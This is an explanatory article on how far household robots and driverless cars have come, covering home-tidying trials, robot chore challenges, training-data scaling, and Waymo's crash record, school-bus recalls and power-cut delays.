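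Success rates were often above 90 per cent for tasks in the training data and between 60 and 80 per cent for unseen tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues warn that they can't always tell which tasks are really new, because their dataset is so large that something similar may appear in it under another name or as a small part of another task. The headphones may be new to the robot, for example, while the wiping movement is not. They argue that recombining old skills is what makes a robot useful in new situations. That is reasonable, but it makes the 60 to 80 per cent hard to apply to a task that shares little with the data.

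### Thirty rented homes

Figure, a company in San Jose, California, that makes humanoid robots, ran a larger test in September 2026. Its earlier videos were impressive. In *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, for example, two humanoids open doors, hang up clothes and make a bed in under two minutes. But these videos showed little about transfer to new places, because Figure had trained the systems on data from the places where they would work, as Fox (2026) explains in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*.

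To test its new model, Helix 2.5, Figure rented 30 homes around San Francisco Bay and collected no training data in them. The robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. The Chinese technology outlet Tencent Tech describes the rules in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and it got no credit for finishing part of a task. An attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Software and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the data that Figure had collected for the three tasks.

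*Figure让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 爱范儿, reports that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 per cent, in a blind evaluation. If the attempts were independent, the true rate is probably between about 52 and 61 per cent. Success rate is a much stricter measure than task progress, so this result can't be compared directly with the π0.5 scores. For example, a robot that put away each toy with 96 per cent reliability would finish a room with 14 toys only about 56 per cent of the time.

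Helix 2.5 also differs from a normal VLA because it started from random weights rather than from a model that had already learned from web images and text. Its first training data came from Index, a huge collection of recordings of people going about everyday activities. Figure's *Helix* and its successor Helix 02 were VLAs. The original Helix used a large, slow model to interpret the scene and a small, fast one to adjust the robot's upper body 200 times a second. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, Helix 02 controlled the whole body and also received readings from touch sensors in the fingertips.

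To test what Index contributed, Figure trained the same network on the same task data without it, and that version succeeded in only 9 per cent of attempts (Fox gives 8 per cent). Because nothing else changed, the comparison is good evidence that recordings of people can teach a robot something it can use in new homes. The success rate also rose predictably as Figure added more Index data.

The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had already collected robot data for all three tasks in other places. Index may also contain many recordings of people making beds. 爱范儿 reports that none of the tasks made up more than 1.90 per cent of the Index data, but people now add about 35 minutes of recordings to Index every second, or some 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, 1.9 per cent of a day's recordings is more than 900 hours.

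The Chinese outlet GeekPark reported in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) that some people in the industry went further and said the model doesn't generalise at all. That is hard to accept for these three tasks given the results in 30 homes, but those results don't show how the robot would do on a fourth task.

Figure also released about four hours of video. In one clip, the robot misses the last object on the floor and tries again from another angle. In another, it tucks in the corners of a quilt. 智东西 reported in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) that the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels. Nobody has published how often the robot recovers from a missed grasp, so the first clip shows only that it sometimes recovers.

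### Epoch AI's grades

In February 2026, before π0.7 and Helix 2.5 came out, the research group Epoch AI published a review of what robots could do on their own. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, judged each task by the best robot for it, considering reliability, speed, cost and transfer. They used five grades:

- **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
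- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots have shown most of the necessary abilities with reasonable reliability in controlled settings.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, but only in a few places or under narrow conditions.
- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, and it is worth the money.

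Picking and placing varied items in warehouses got the top grade, partly because of Vulcan and Stretch. None of the six household tasks got above the middle one:

| Household task | Grade in February 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Complete recipes, and learning new ones from a few examples |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Accurate pouring, and transfer to other plants |
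| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | One robot that could do the whole job |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Removing the bag from an indoor bin and closing it |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Commercial use on a normal mix of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Reliable success at the first attempt |

Rivière and Denain concluded that researchers had rarely shown that robots' skills transfer to new settings, and that this was the main obstacle to moving from demonstrations to everyday use. Most of the robots they reviewed had practised one task in one place. Laundry and tidying were the exceptions, largely because Physical Intelligence had run tests in new homes. They advised readers not to assume transfer unless a test showed it. They considered speed less important, since a household robot can work slowly while its owner is out.

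Results since then would probably raise only the cooking grade. Rivière and Denain gave cooking the lowest grade partly because no robot had attempted to learn new recipes by building on its existing skills. π0.7 has since learned to load and unload an air fryer and toast a bagel from spoken coaching, and it can peel and slice vegetables. These are more than fragments of cooking, though not yet a pasta dish or a salad, so "significant limits in lab" now seems fairer. π0.7 can also replace the bag in a bin, which was one of the missing steps in taking out the trash. The robot would still have to close the old bag and carry it to an outdoor bin, so the grade for that task should stay the same.

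Helix 2.5 supports the current grade for tidying a bedroom but doesn't raise it. In a pilot deployment, robots do real work for people, but Figure ran its test in homes it had rented for the purpose. A robot that fails to finish 44 per cent of its jobs would also be a poor product. The π0.7 result doesn't raise the grade for laundry either, because folding a shirt with different robot arms doesn't show that a robot can handle a family's washing every week.

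The newer results also weaken the claim that transfer is the main bottleneck, at least for chores a robot has practised elsewhere. π0.5 did about as well in new rooms as a model trained in those rooms. With half as much task data, Helix 2.5 matched the success rate that Helix 02 had reached in a single place where Figure had collected data. In both cases the robots still failed often, even when they had trained in the place where they were tested. For these chores, the bigger problem now seems to be doing the job reliably anywhere.

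Robots still struggle with tasks and situations outside their training data. Rivière and Denain suspected that a new kitchen might be easier for a robot than familiar objects in an unfamiliar state, such as dried food on a plate or a dishwasher with one gap left. Figure's tests started with toys on the floor, an unmade bed and unfolded towels, so they varied the homes and objects much more than the starting state of each task. Nobody has yet published a comparable test with a nearly full dishwasher.

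## The household tasks of the Robot Olympics

Physical Intelligence and Figure chose the chores for their own home tests, but in September 2025 Benjie Holson published a list of 15 chores for any robot to try, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. Holson is a roboticist who works with Rodney Brooks at Robust.AI. The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, whose events included kickboxing, had disappointed him because he thought people cared more about robots that do chores. He promised a medal to the first robot to do each chore and demonstrated the tasks himself.

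| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a push door with a round knob | Go through a self-closing push door with a lever handle | Go through a self-closing pull door with a lever handle |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, and do up a button |
| Tools | Clean a window with a spray bottle and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Find the right key on a ring and turn it in a lock |
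| Fingertips | Roll up a pair of socks | Use a dog poop bag | Peel an orange without tools |
| Wet jobs | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Clean peanut butter off its own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

The robot had to be a general-purpose machine working by itself, and the video had to run at normal speed without cuts. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken.

Holson started from what imitation learning could already do, with researchers typically teleoperating a robot through the same 10 to 30 seconds of activity hundreds of times. He saw four limits to this method. The operator couldn't feel the forces on the robot's wrists, had no sense of touch, and could do little with the fingers except open and close them. He guessed from videos that the robots were accurate only to within 1 to 3 cm. Folding towels avoids these problems because a robot can pinch the cloth,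 see how it is holding it, and be off by a centimetre. Putting a key in a lock requires much more precision, and spreading peanut butter requires pressing hard enough to move it without tearing the bread.

He expected robots to start completing the bronze tasks within a month or two and the hardest ones to remain unsolved for a year or more. He thought the dress shirt was three to ten years away, because buttons are difficult and few strong robot hands would fit down a sleeve. IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October by getting a robot through the round-knob door in 18 seconds.

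### Eleven chores in three months

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (22 December 2025) has videos of the company's robots attempting 11 of the tasks. The robots went through the self-closing pull door, turned a sock inside out, used a key, made a sandwich and washed a greasy pan. For each task, the team recorded examples and fine-tuned a model based on π0.6. Most tasks needed under nine hours of recordings, and the sock needed about eight.

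The policies succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts on average, with average task progress of 72 per cent. This success rate is low for a useful robot but enough for a medal, because Holson asks for only one good video. A robot that succeeds 52 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. Physical Intelligence also had a reinforcement learning method for making policies more reliable but did not use it fully here.

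The team also fine-tuned an ordinary image-and-text model without π0.6's robot pretraining. It didn't succeed at any of the tasks, and its average task progress was 9 per cent.

The count of 11 is slightly generous. It includes the orange, which the robot peeled with a metal tool because its gripper couldn't do the job alone. Holson's rules forbid tools, so Physical Intelligence doesn't count that attempt as a success. The gripper was also too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so the robot didn't attempt the dress shirt. In the key task, Holson wanted someone to drop the keys into the robot's hand, but the robot picked its key up from a table. The team used arms fixed in place for some tasks. That probably mattered little for a job like spreading peanut butter, though a robot that has to drive up to the table can also stop in a bad position.

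Some of Holson's readers also complained that the robots in cleaning videos mostly waved the sponge around. Cleaning is hard to judge from a video, and the average success rate depends on what the team accepted as clean.

### A harder list

In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. He had thought home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He still expects a long gap between a laboratory video and a product. The same policy might fail with a different table, lighting or sock, and he thinks each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data.

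In early 2026 Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, set 15 more tasks:

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | Catch a thrown egg | Fry an egg and slide it onto a plate | Separate the yolk using the shell |
| Tools | Clean up a large ketchup spill, leaving no residue | Hammer a nail in flush | Wind up a yo-yo and throw it once |
| Bedroom | Make a bed | Put on a fitted sheet | Put a cover on a duvet |
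| Fingertips | Open a granola bar | Turn to page 67 of a paperback while holding it | Deal five cards and sort them in the hand |
| Whole body | Carry a coffee table through a door with a person | Take out the trash | Get into a car and buckle up |

The ketchup task addresses the complaint about sponges. Several of the other tasks depend on speed, which the first list hardly tested. An egg that rises 30 cm on its way to the robot is in the air for about half a second. A model like π0.7, which computes new movements two or three times a second, could correct its aim about once in that time. Holson allows much longer for the duvet cover, giving a robot ten times as long as he takes himself, or 46 minutes.

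Holson also listed the tasks that remained from the first round: the self-closing push door, the dress shirt, the orange without a tool, and the key task done with the keys in one hand throughout. Sunday Robotics had rolled up the socks.

The Chinese company Star Motion Era (星动纪元) entered three of the original tasks in April 2026. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that it won all three. According to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*, the company's robot peeled an orange without tools in 1 minute 47 seconds, while Physical Intelligence's robot took 2 minutes 46 seconds using a tool. It used a key in 49 seconds, compared with 66 for Physical Intelligence's robot. It turned a sock inside out in 64 seconds after training on 120 examples, compared with the 176 examples Physical Intelligence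 had used. The times meet Holson's rule that a later challenger must be at least 25 per cent faster than the current winner, but they don't indicate how often the robot succeeds.

Il Foglio's *Record-breaking humanoids* (2026) reports that the 2027 Beijing games will also include preparing complex dishes and ironing clothes.

### Does a robot need touch?

Brooks had used Holson's list in September 2025 to support his argument that today's humanoids won't become dexterous. He argued that learning from huge datasets has worked for speech, pictures and text, but that engineers in each field first put the data into a form based on human perception or language. Speech systems, for example, typically cut the sound into pieces of about 25 milliseconds and split each piece into frequency bands. These methods grew out of telephone engineers' work on which parts of a voice a listener needs. Touch has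 no such history, because nobody developed a technology to record it, send it and play it back. Yet Figure and Tesla were training humanoids on video of people, which leaves touch out. Brooks thought this was probably "an expensive mistake".

He points to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory, which also did the grip experiments with sandpaper and silk. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes four times as long.

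This is good evidence that people rely on touch, but weaker evidence that robots need it. The woman had used her fingertips all her life and lost feeling in them just before the test. A robot that has never had touch may learn to get the same information another way. The woman also managed to light the match, in less than half the time Holson's rules would have allowed.

Holson had similarly predicted that spreading peanut butter and wiping glass would need force feedback, and that keys and socks would need hands with many fingers. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, in a passage that *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprints. On a visit to Physical Intelligence, he learned that its robots have no force sensors.

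He thinks they judge force by watching things bend. A camera on the wrist gives the network a close view of the gripper, so it can see the rubber on the fingers deform or the knife sink into the bread. If the rubber gives way by 1 mm for every 2 newtons, and one pixel covers half a millimetre, a shift of one pixel means a change of about 1 newton. The network can do better by combining many pixels, but a resolution of 1 newton is already fine enough for peanut butter. It would be coarse for holding a dry mug the way people do, with only about half a newton to spare on each finger, but a robot can usually squeeze harder.

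The Olympics results therefore refute the claim that these tasks need touch sensors. They are weaker evidence about learning from video of people, the approach Brooks criticised, because Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its model on recordings of robots doing the tasks. Someone who spreads peanut butter by remote control has to judge the pressure mostly by eye, so the recording captures most of the information they used. A video of someone spreading it by hand leaves out what they feel through the knife. Robots without touch sensors may therefore learn better from recordings made by people who also had to work without touch.

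Brooks was also writing about humanoids that could do any manual job as well as a person, and a 52 per cent success rate on tasks an eight-year-old can do falls far short of that. In April 2026, after a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record, he told Scientific American that seeing a robot do one thing well "fools us" into assuming it is generally as capable as a person. People could easily make the same mistake about the household tasks, because one policy was fine-tuned for each.

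The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Machine Heart attributes Star Motion Era's results to pretraining, attention to details such as a keyhole in glaring light, and frequent replanning. But Figure, one of the companies Brooks had criticised, gave Helix 02 touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms. Xiaomi used a touch-based model called TacRefineNet to refine the grip of a humanoid in its car factory. The robot fitted nuts on both sides of a part at once, and ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026) reports that it succeeded 90.2 per cent of the time over three hours, at the required pace of 76 seconds per cycle. That is about 140 cycles, of which roughly 14 failed.

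These reports don't compare the same robot with and without touch sensors, so they don't show how much touch contributes. Companies' decisions about using the sensors may depend as much on cost as on need. Holson describes touch sensors as far behind cameras, more expensive and more delicate. If cameras alone make a robot mostly reliable, companies have a good reason to put off adding touch sensors until they need the last few per cent of reliability.

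### Why practice at other tasks helps

The model without robot pretraining had learned from the web what a sandwich is, but it got only 9 per cent of the way through the tasks. Eight hours of recordings contain at most a few hundred attempts at a task that takes a minute or two. From these, a network without robot pretraining has to learn how the sock behaves, as well as how to judge distance from its cameras, how the arm responds to commands and what a good grip looks like. A model with robot pretraining has already learned most of these general skills, so the eight hours can be used to teach it how the sock behaves.

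Physical Intelligence says the gap in the web data exists because nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a pan, since everyone can already do it and hardly anyone could put it into words.

Generalist AI, a company that former Google DeepMind researchers helped found, uses the term "physical commonsense" for what the pretraining supplies, meaning the small corrections people make without thinking, such as nudging a book sideways to make room for their fingers. The company argues that this ability comes from moving, feeling the result and moving again, so the training data has to include that loop. Teleoperation tends to damage the loop because the controls lag and give little sense of touch, so operators move slowly and deliberately. Speeding up the recordings doesn't fully solve the problem, because a dropped object in the real world won't fall twice as fast.

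Generalist AI therefore gives people lightweight handheld devices that work much like robot grippers. People use these devices for jobs such as peeling potatoes, knitting and painting miniatures. The company's GEN-0 model learned from more than 270,000 hours of such real-world handling, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. The company's videos show a robot catching a slipping washer and nudging it twice to get it into a tight foam slot. They also show a robot pushing a box of mints away from the wall of a bin to make room for its fingers.

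Generalist AI describes these moves as going "just a little more" beyond what the fine-tuning examples would lead one to expect. People surely nudged many boxes during the 270,000 hours, so the moves aren't necessarily new to the model. The useful result is that the model reused the move at the right moment. These clips, too, were selected.

Russ Tedrake at MIT saw something similar when his team taught a two-armed robot to core and slice apples. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports that as the team added demonstrations of several tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program. Tedrake calls this something like common sense for dexterous tasks. But he also thinks robots will need sensors for force and touch.

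### What 100,000 hours buys

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) gives the most detailed public measurements of the benefits of pretraining. Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours of recordings with handheld grippers fitted with cameras, known as UMI devices. A person uses the gripper directly, so it records the exact movements without a robot. According to the company's summary, the recordings cover more than 1,700 settings, including homes, shops and factories.

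There were too many recordings to label by hand, so a program cut them into clips of equal length, and a model that understands pictures described how the gripper and the objects had changed in each one. This took about two weeks. Xiaomi's VLA learned to produce the movements that lead from the start of a clip to the described result. The team then trained it further on about 10,000 hours of other data, including more than 7,200 hours of robots doing chores in real homes. In this stage it learned to control robots and follow ordinary instructions.

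At 16 waking hours a day, 100,000 hours is about 17 years. An eight-year-old has been awake for less than half that, about 47,000 hours, and can do all of Holson's original tasks, according to Brooks. So a lack of hours alone can't explain why robots are worse at them, especially since children spend many of their hours sitting in school or watching television. A child also feels what it touches, chooses what to try next, sees what its own mistakes lead to, and starts with a nervous system that evolution has shaped for physical tasks.

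For the scaling experiments, the team used at most 20,000 of the hours because computing was expensive. It trained copies of a 5-billion-weight model on different amounts of this data, gave them all the same second stage of training, and tested them in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. The four tasks were putting away shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa, all of which were in the second-stage data. The team reports these success rates, except that the figure for 10,000 hours follows from its statement that the last doubling added 6 points:

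| Pretraining on handheld-gripper data | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 74% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% | 47% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% | 31% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% | 25% |

The first 2,500 hours of pretraining doubled the success rate, with the largest gains on tasks where the robot had to push against things. Without pretraining it never put the shoes away, but with all 20,000 hours it succeeded 75 per cent of the time. Its success without touch sensors is further evidence that experience can make up for some of what touch provides.

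Each doubling of the data after the first 2,500 hours removed about a fifth of the remaining failures. If that continued, the failure rate F after D hours would be

$$F(D) \approx 25\% \times 0.81^{\log_2(D/20{,}000)}$$

At 100,000 hours this gives a failure rate of about 15 per cent. To get down to 1 per cent, the model would need about 15 more doublings, or some 800 million hours. The curve is drawn through only three points, so it is not reliable that far out. The numbers of attempts also seem to have been small, since the three sizes of model scored 58, 75 and 92 per cent on the shoe task, which is what 7, 9 and 11 successes out of 12 would give. Still, the curve gives a reason to doubt that more of the same data will be the cheapest way to make a robot reliable at a particular chore. Practising that chore with reinforcement learning may well cost less.

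The success rate also rose with model size, from 61 per cent with 2.6 billion weights to 75 per cent with 5.1 billion and 79 per cent with 10.5 billion. Prediction error varied less with model size than with the amount of data, so the team concluded that data was the main constraint. The model also overfitted the smaller datasets. After a while, further training made it worse at predicting movements it had not seen, because it was memorising the examples.

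Pretraining also reduced the data needed to learn new tasks. The team fine-tuned its model on four tasks that were not in its own robot data: packing a phone, loading laundry, refilling a printer and packing a box. With under ten hours of examples per task on average, the model succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts, compared with 40 per cent for π0.5. With four times as much data, the success rates were 85 and 53 per cent. Each task's success rate comes from ten attempts, so a difference of ten percentage points on one task means little. On the printer task, for example, the score fell from 70 to 60 per cent when the team added data.

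The model struggles to combine skills in ways that its training data doesn't cover. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, it succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts at single steps it had practised, 57 per cent at longer tasks it had practised, and 32 per cent at longer tasks it had not practised. The last figure was more than twice the best earlier result, but a household robot would meet unfamiliar combinations of skills every day.

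### Learning from people without grippers

A head-mounted camera is less trouble than even a handheld gripper, because people could wear one all day while working as usual. *world models for robotics* argues for recording this kind of first-person video on a huge scale, and calculates that 100 million hours would be only about 150 human lifetimes.

Recordings of bare hands are harder to learn from, though. A handheld gripper resembles the one on the robot, and its sensors record where it went. With a bare hand, software must estimate the positions of five fingers from the picture and then work out what a robot with a different hand should do.

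Robots have quickly become better at learning from video of people. In September 2025 Figure showed a robot that responded to commands such as "go to the fridge" after training only on such video, according to *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot*. The robot only had to move around a room, which is easier than handling objects. Three months later Physical Intelligence published work on how robot models gain the ability to learn from human video as they scale. Figure's Index recordings later accounted for most of Helix 2.5's success in strangers' homes. The videos of people reduced the need for robot data, but the model still needed robot recordings of each chore.

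### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg thinks robots are much further behind. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and pictures used to train a large image-and-text model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had taken just under a year to collect. At that pace, collecting a robot dataset of the same size would take 100,000 years. He told The Robot Report, in *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), that eight hours of teleoperation produces only eight hours of data.

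Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, sets out the arithmetic for text. A good reader manages about 300 words a minute, and a word is about 1.3 tokens, so the reading time is

$$\text{years} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{1.3 \times 300 \times 525{,}960}$$

where 525,960 is the number of minutes in a year. Reading without a break, a person gets through about 205 million tokens a year, so 20 trillion tokens would take nearly 100,000 years. Sawtell-Rickson arrives at a smaller gap of about 20,000 years, from a total of 100 million hours of reading. The size of the gap depends heavily on which model's training data one counts, but it is enormous on any of these assumptions.

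Goldberg's conclusion about timing depends on how fast data is collected, and that pace has already changed. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours are 11 years of continuous recording, and Generalist AI's 270,000 hours are 31 years. At the rate people now add to Figure's Index, collecting 100,000 years of recordings would take about 48 years. Goldberg would probably not count most of this data, because he requires video together with the robot's motor commands. The dispute is partly about whether recordings of people can replace recordings of robots, and Helix 2.5 suggests they can to some extent.

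*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* gives a more optimistic calculation. It aims for 2 trillion tokens, the amount behind Llama 2, a language model from 2023. A robot that records ten useful tokens a second would need over 6,000 years. The article raises this to 70,000 years, because no robot works day and night or learns something new every second. It then divides by 1,000 for a fleet of robots, by 10 for simulated data and by 10 again for human video:

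$$\frac{70{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 10 \times 10} = 0.7 \text{ years}$$

The article's estimate for the cost of running such a fleet is around a billion dollars. The last step of its reasoning is the least certain, as is acknowledged in the article. Multiplying the two factors of ten assumes that simulation and video teach the robot different things, and that each makes the other more useful. If their benefits only add, each year of robot data comes with the equivalent of 20 more years from simulation and video, and the job takes over three years. If the hard part is the contact between gripper and object, which simulation gets wrong and video doesn't show, the fleet might have to collect nearly all the data itself, and that would take 70 years.

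For this reason, Goldberg doubts both substitutes. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he thinks software cannot reliably recover exact finger movements from it. He accepts that general-purpose robots will eventually learn mostly from data, but he doesn't expect humanoid butlers or surgeons within ten years.

At a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, roboticists debated the motion that data will solve robotics. Tedrake and Daniela Rus, also of MIT, spoke for it. Rus said that models from physics work only in controlled settings, and that none covers a task like folding laundry. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT answered that without models, robots may work "until they suddenly don't". Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland added that robot data is scarce and household tasks vary endlessly, so just collecting more data could still produce brittle robots. Xiaomi's later results support Rus and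 Tedrake's view that more data helps, though the 32 per cent on unfamiliar combinations supports Billard's worry about brittleness.

Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, makes robots that sort packages, and a person helps when one drops something. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and gathered 22 years' worth of data. This data costs little because customers pay for the work, but it is nearly all about packages. Goldberg suggests extending it to one neighbouring skill at a time, and Ambi's robots have gone from sorting packages to stacking them.

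## Driverless cars and rare situations

Driverless taxis already do roughly what Goldberg proposes, since they collect data while carrying paying customers. They also have the longest public record of any AI that acts in the physical world, partly because US regulators make their operators report crashes. The best-documented service is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It started in 2009 as a Google project and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). American insurers fund the institute's research.

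### Why ordinary driving came first

Computers could handle much of ordinary driving long before 2020. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's university, travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan. A computer steered for 98 per cent of the 2,850 miles, while the researchers worked the accelerator and brake. A driverless taxi also has to handle the other 2 per cent, which came to about 50 miles on that trip.

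Driving is in some ways easier to learn than a chore. A car needs little more than a steering angle and a speed, whereas π0.5 outputs 18 or 19 numbers at every step. Driving also leaves more room for error. A car 2 m wide in a 3.6 m freeway lane has about 80 cm to spare on each side. Rivière and Denain make the same point about robots indoors, which can be 10 cm off when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass. A car should also touch only the road, so its designers have far fewer contact forces to account for. And a car can record its own steering wheel and pedals while a person drives, which gives engineers, at little extra cost, examples for its software to imitate.

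Traffic lights, lane changes and parked cars come up on almost every trip, so even a small fleet soon records thousands of examples. But a driver may go years without seeing a mattress on the freeway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, and each turns up on average once in 10 million miles. A car would meet one about every 10,000 miles, which is less than a year's driving for a typical American. But a million miles of recordings would contain only about 95 of the 1,000, and 10 million miles about 630. Real situations are even harder to cover, because some are far rarer than others and nobody has a list of them.

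Collecting more ordinary driving doesn't help much, because training reduces a network's average error over all the recordings. If a share q of the recordings shows a rare situation, the average error is

$$L = (1-q)\,L_{\text{common}} + q\,L_{\text{rare}}$$

Suppose that q, the share of examples showing the rare situation, is one in a million, and that the error is 0.1 in common situations and 10 in the rare one. Eliminating the rare error completely would lower the average error by 0.00001. Improving ordinary driving by 1 per cent would lower it by 0.001, so training to reduce the average favours small improvements to what the network already does well. Ten times as many recordings of the same kind would contain ten times as many rare examples, but q would stay the same.

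### Waymo's record in 2026

By November 2026, Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*) and operated in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In September, its cars completed about 1.5 million rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

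Through June 2026 the cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes their crash rates beside an estimate for human drivers, which it adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The rates include crashes that were somebody else's fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
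| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance.

Waymo makes this comparison itself, but other researchers can check it because the crash data come from reports Waymo must file with the government. IIHS did a similar analysis of 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had. Injury crashes were 81 per cent lower, almost the same as Waymo's figure of 82 per cent. The crash rate was 35 per cent lower in San Francisco but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

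The figures cover a restricted kind of driving. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The table also omits serious driving errors that don't lead to a crash.

### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. The rule is awkward for software because a parked bus is an ordinary obstacle to drive around until its lights come on, and then drivers in both directions may have to wait.

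Waymo's cars generally slowed or stopped for school buses but did not always wait long enough. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, describes cars that set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The Austin school district listed 19 cases in a November 2025 letter to Waymo, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the regulator to the company.

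Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made updates to resolve the problem, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. A recall of driverless cars can be just a software update, and the affected cars already had the new software.

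*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus stopped to pick up children, and an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the car's software but does not steer. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, one of them behind the Waymo.

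The software had stopped the car in the right place and sent the right question, so better training of the software alone would not have prevented this mistake. A person answering from hundreds of miles away has only the information from the car's sensors and video link, and may be under pressure to answer quickly.

In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the 2025 recall had worked (Chen 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The update clearly did not end the problem, but it may still have helped. Nearly a year had passed since that date and the fleet had grown, so more incidents would have been likely even at a lower rate per mile.

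### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat dark lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day.

At some of them, though, a car first sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some stood still in already jammed streets.

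A small excess of requests is enough to cause long delays. Suppose the agents can answer 200 requests an hour and 300 arrive. After one hour, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait half an hour. A staff large enough for a normal day, when the cars' difficulties are scattered, could still fall far behind when one event affects every car in the area. Some Waymos were also blocking others, according to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

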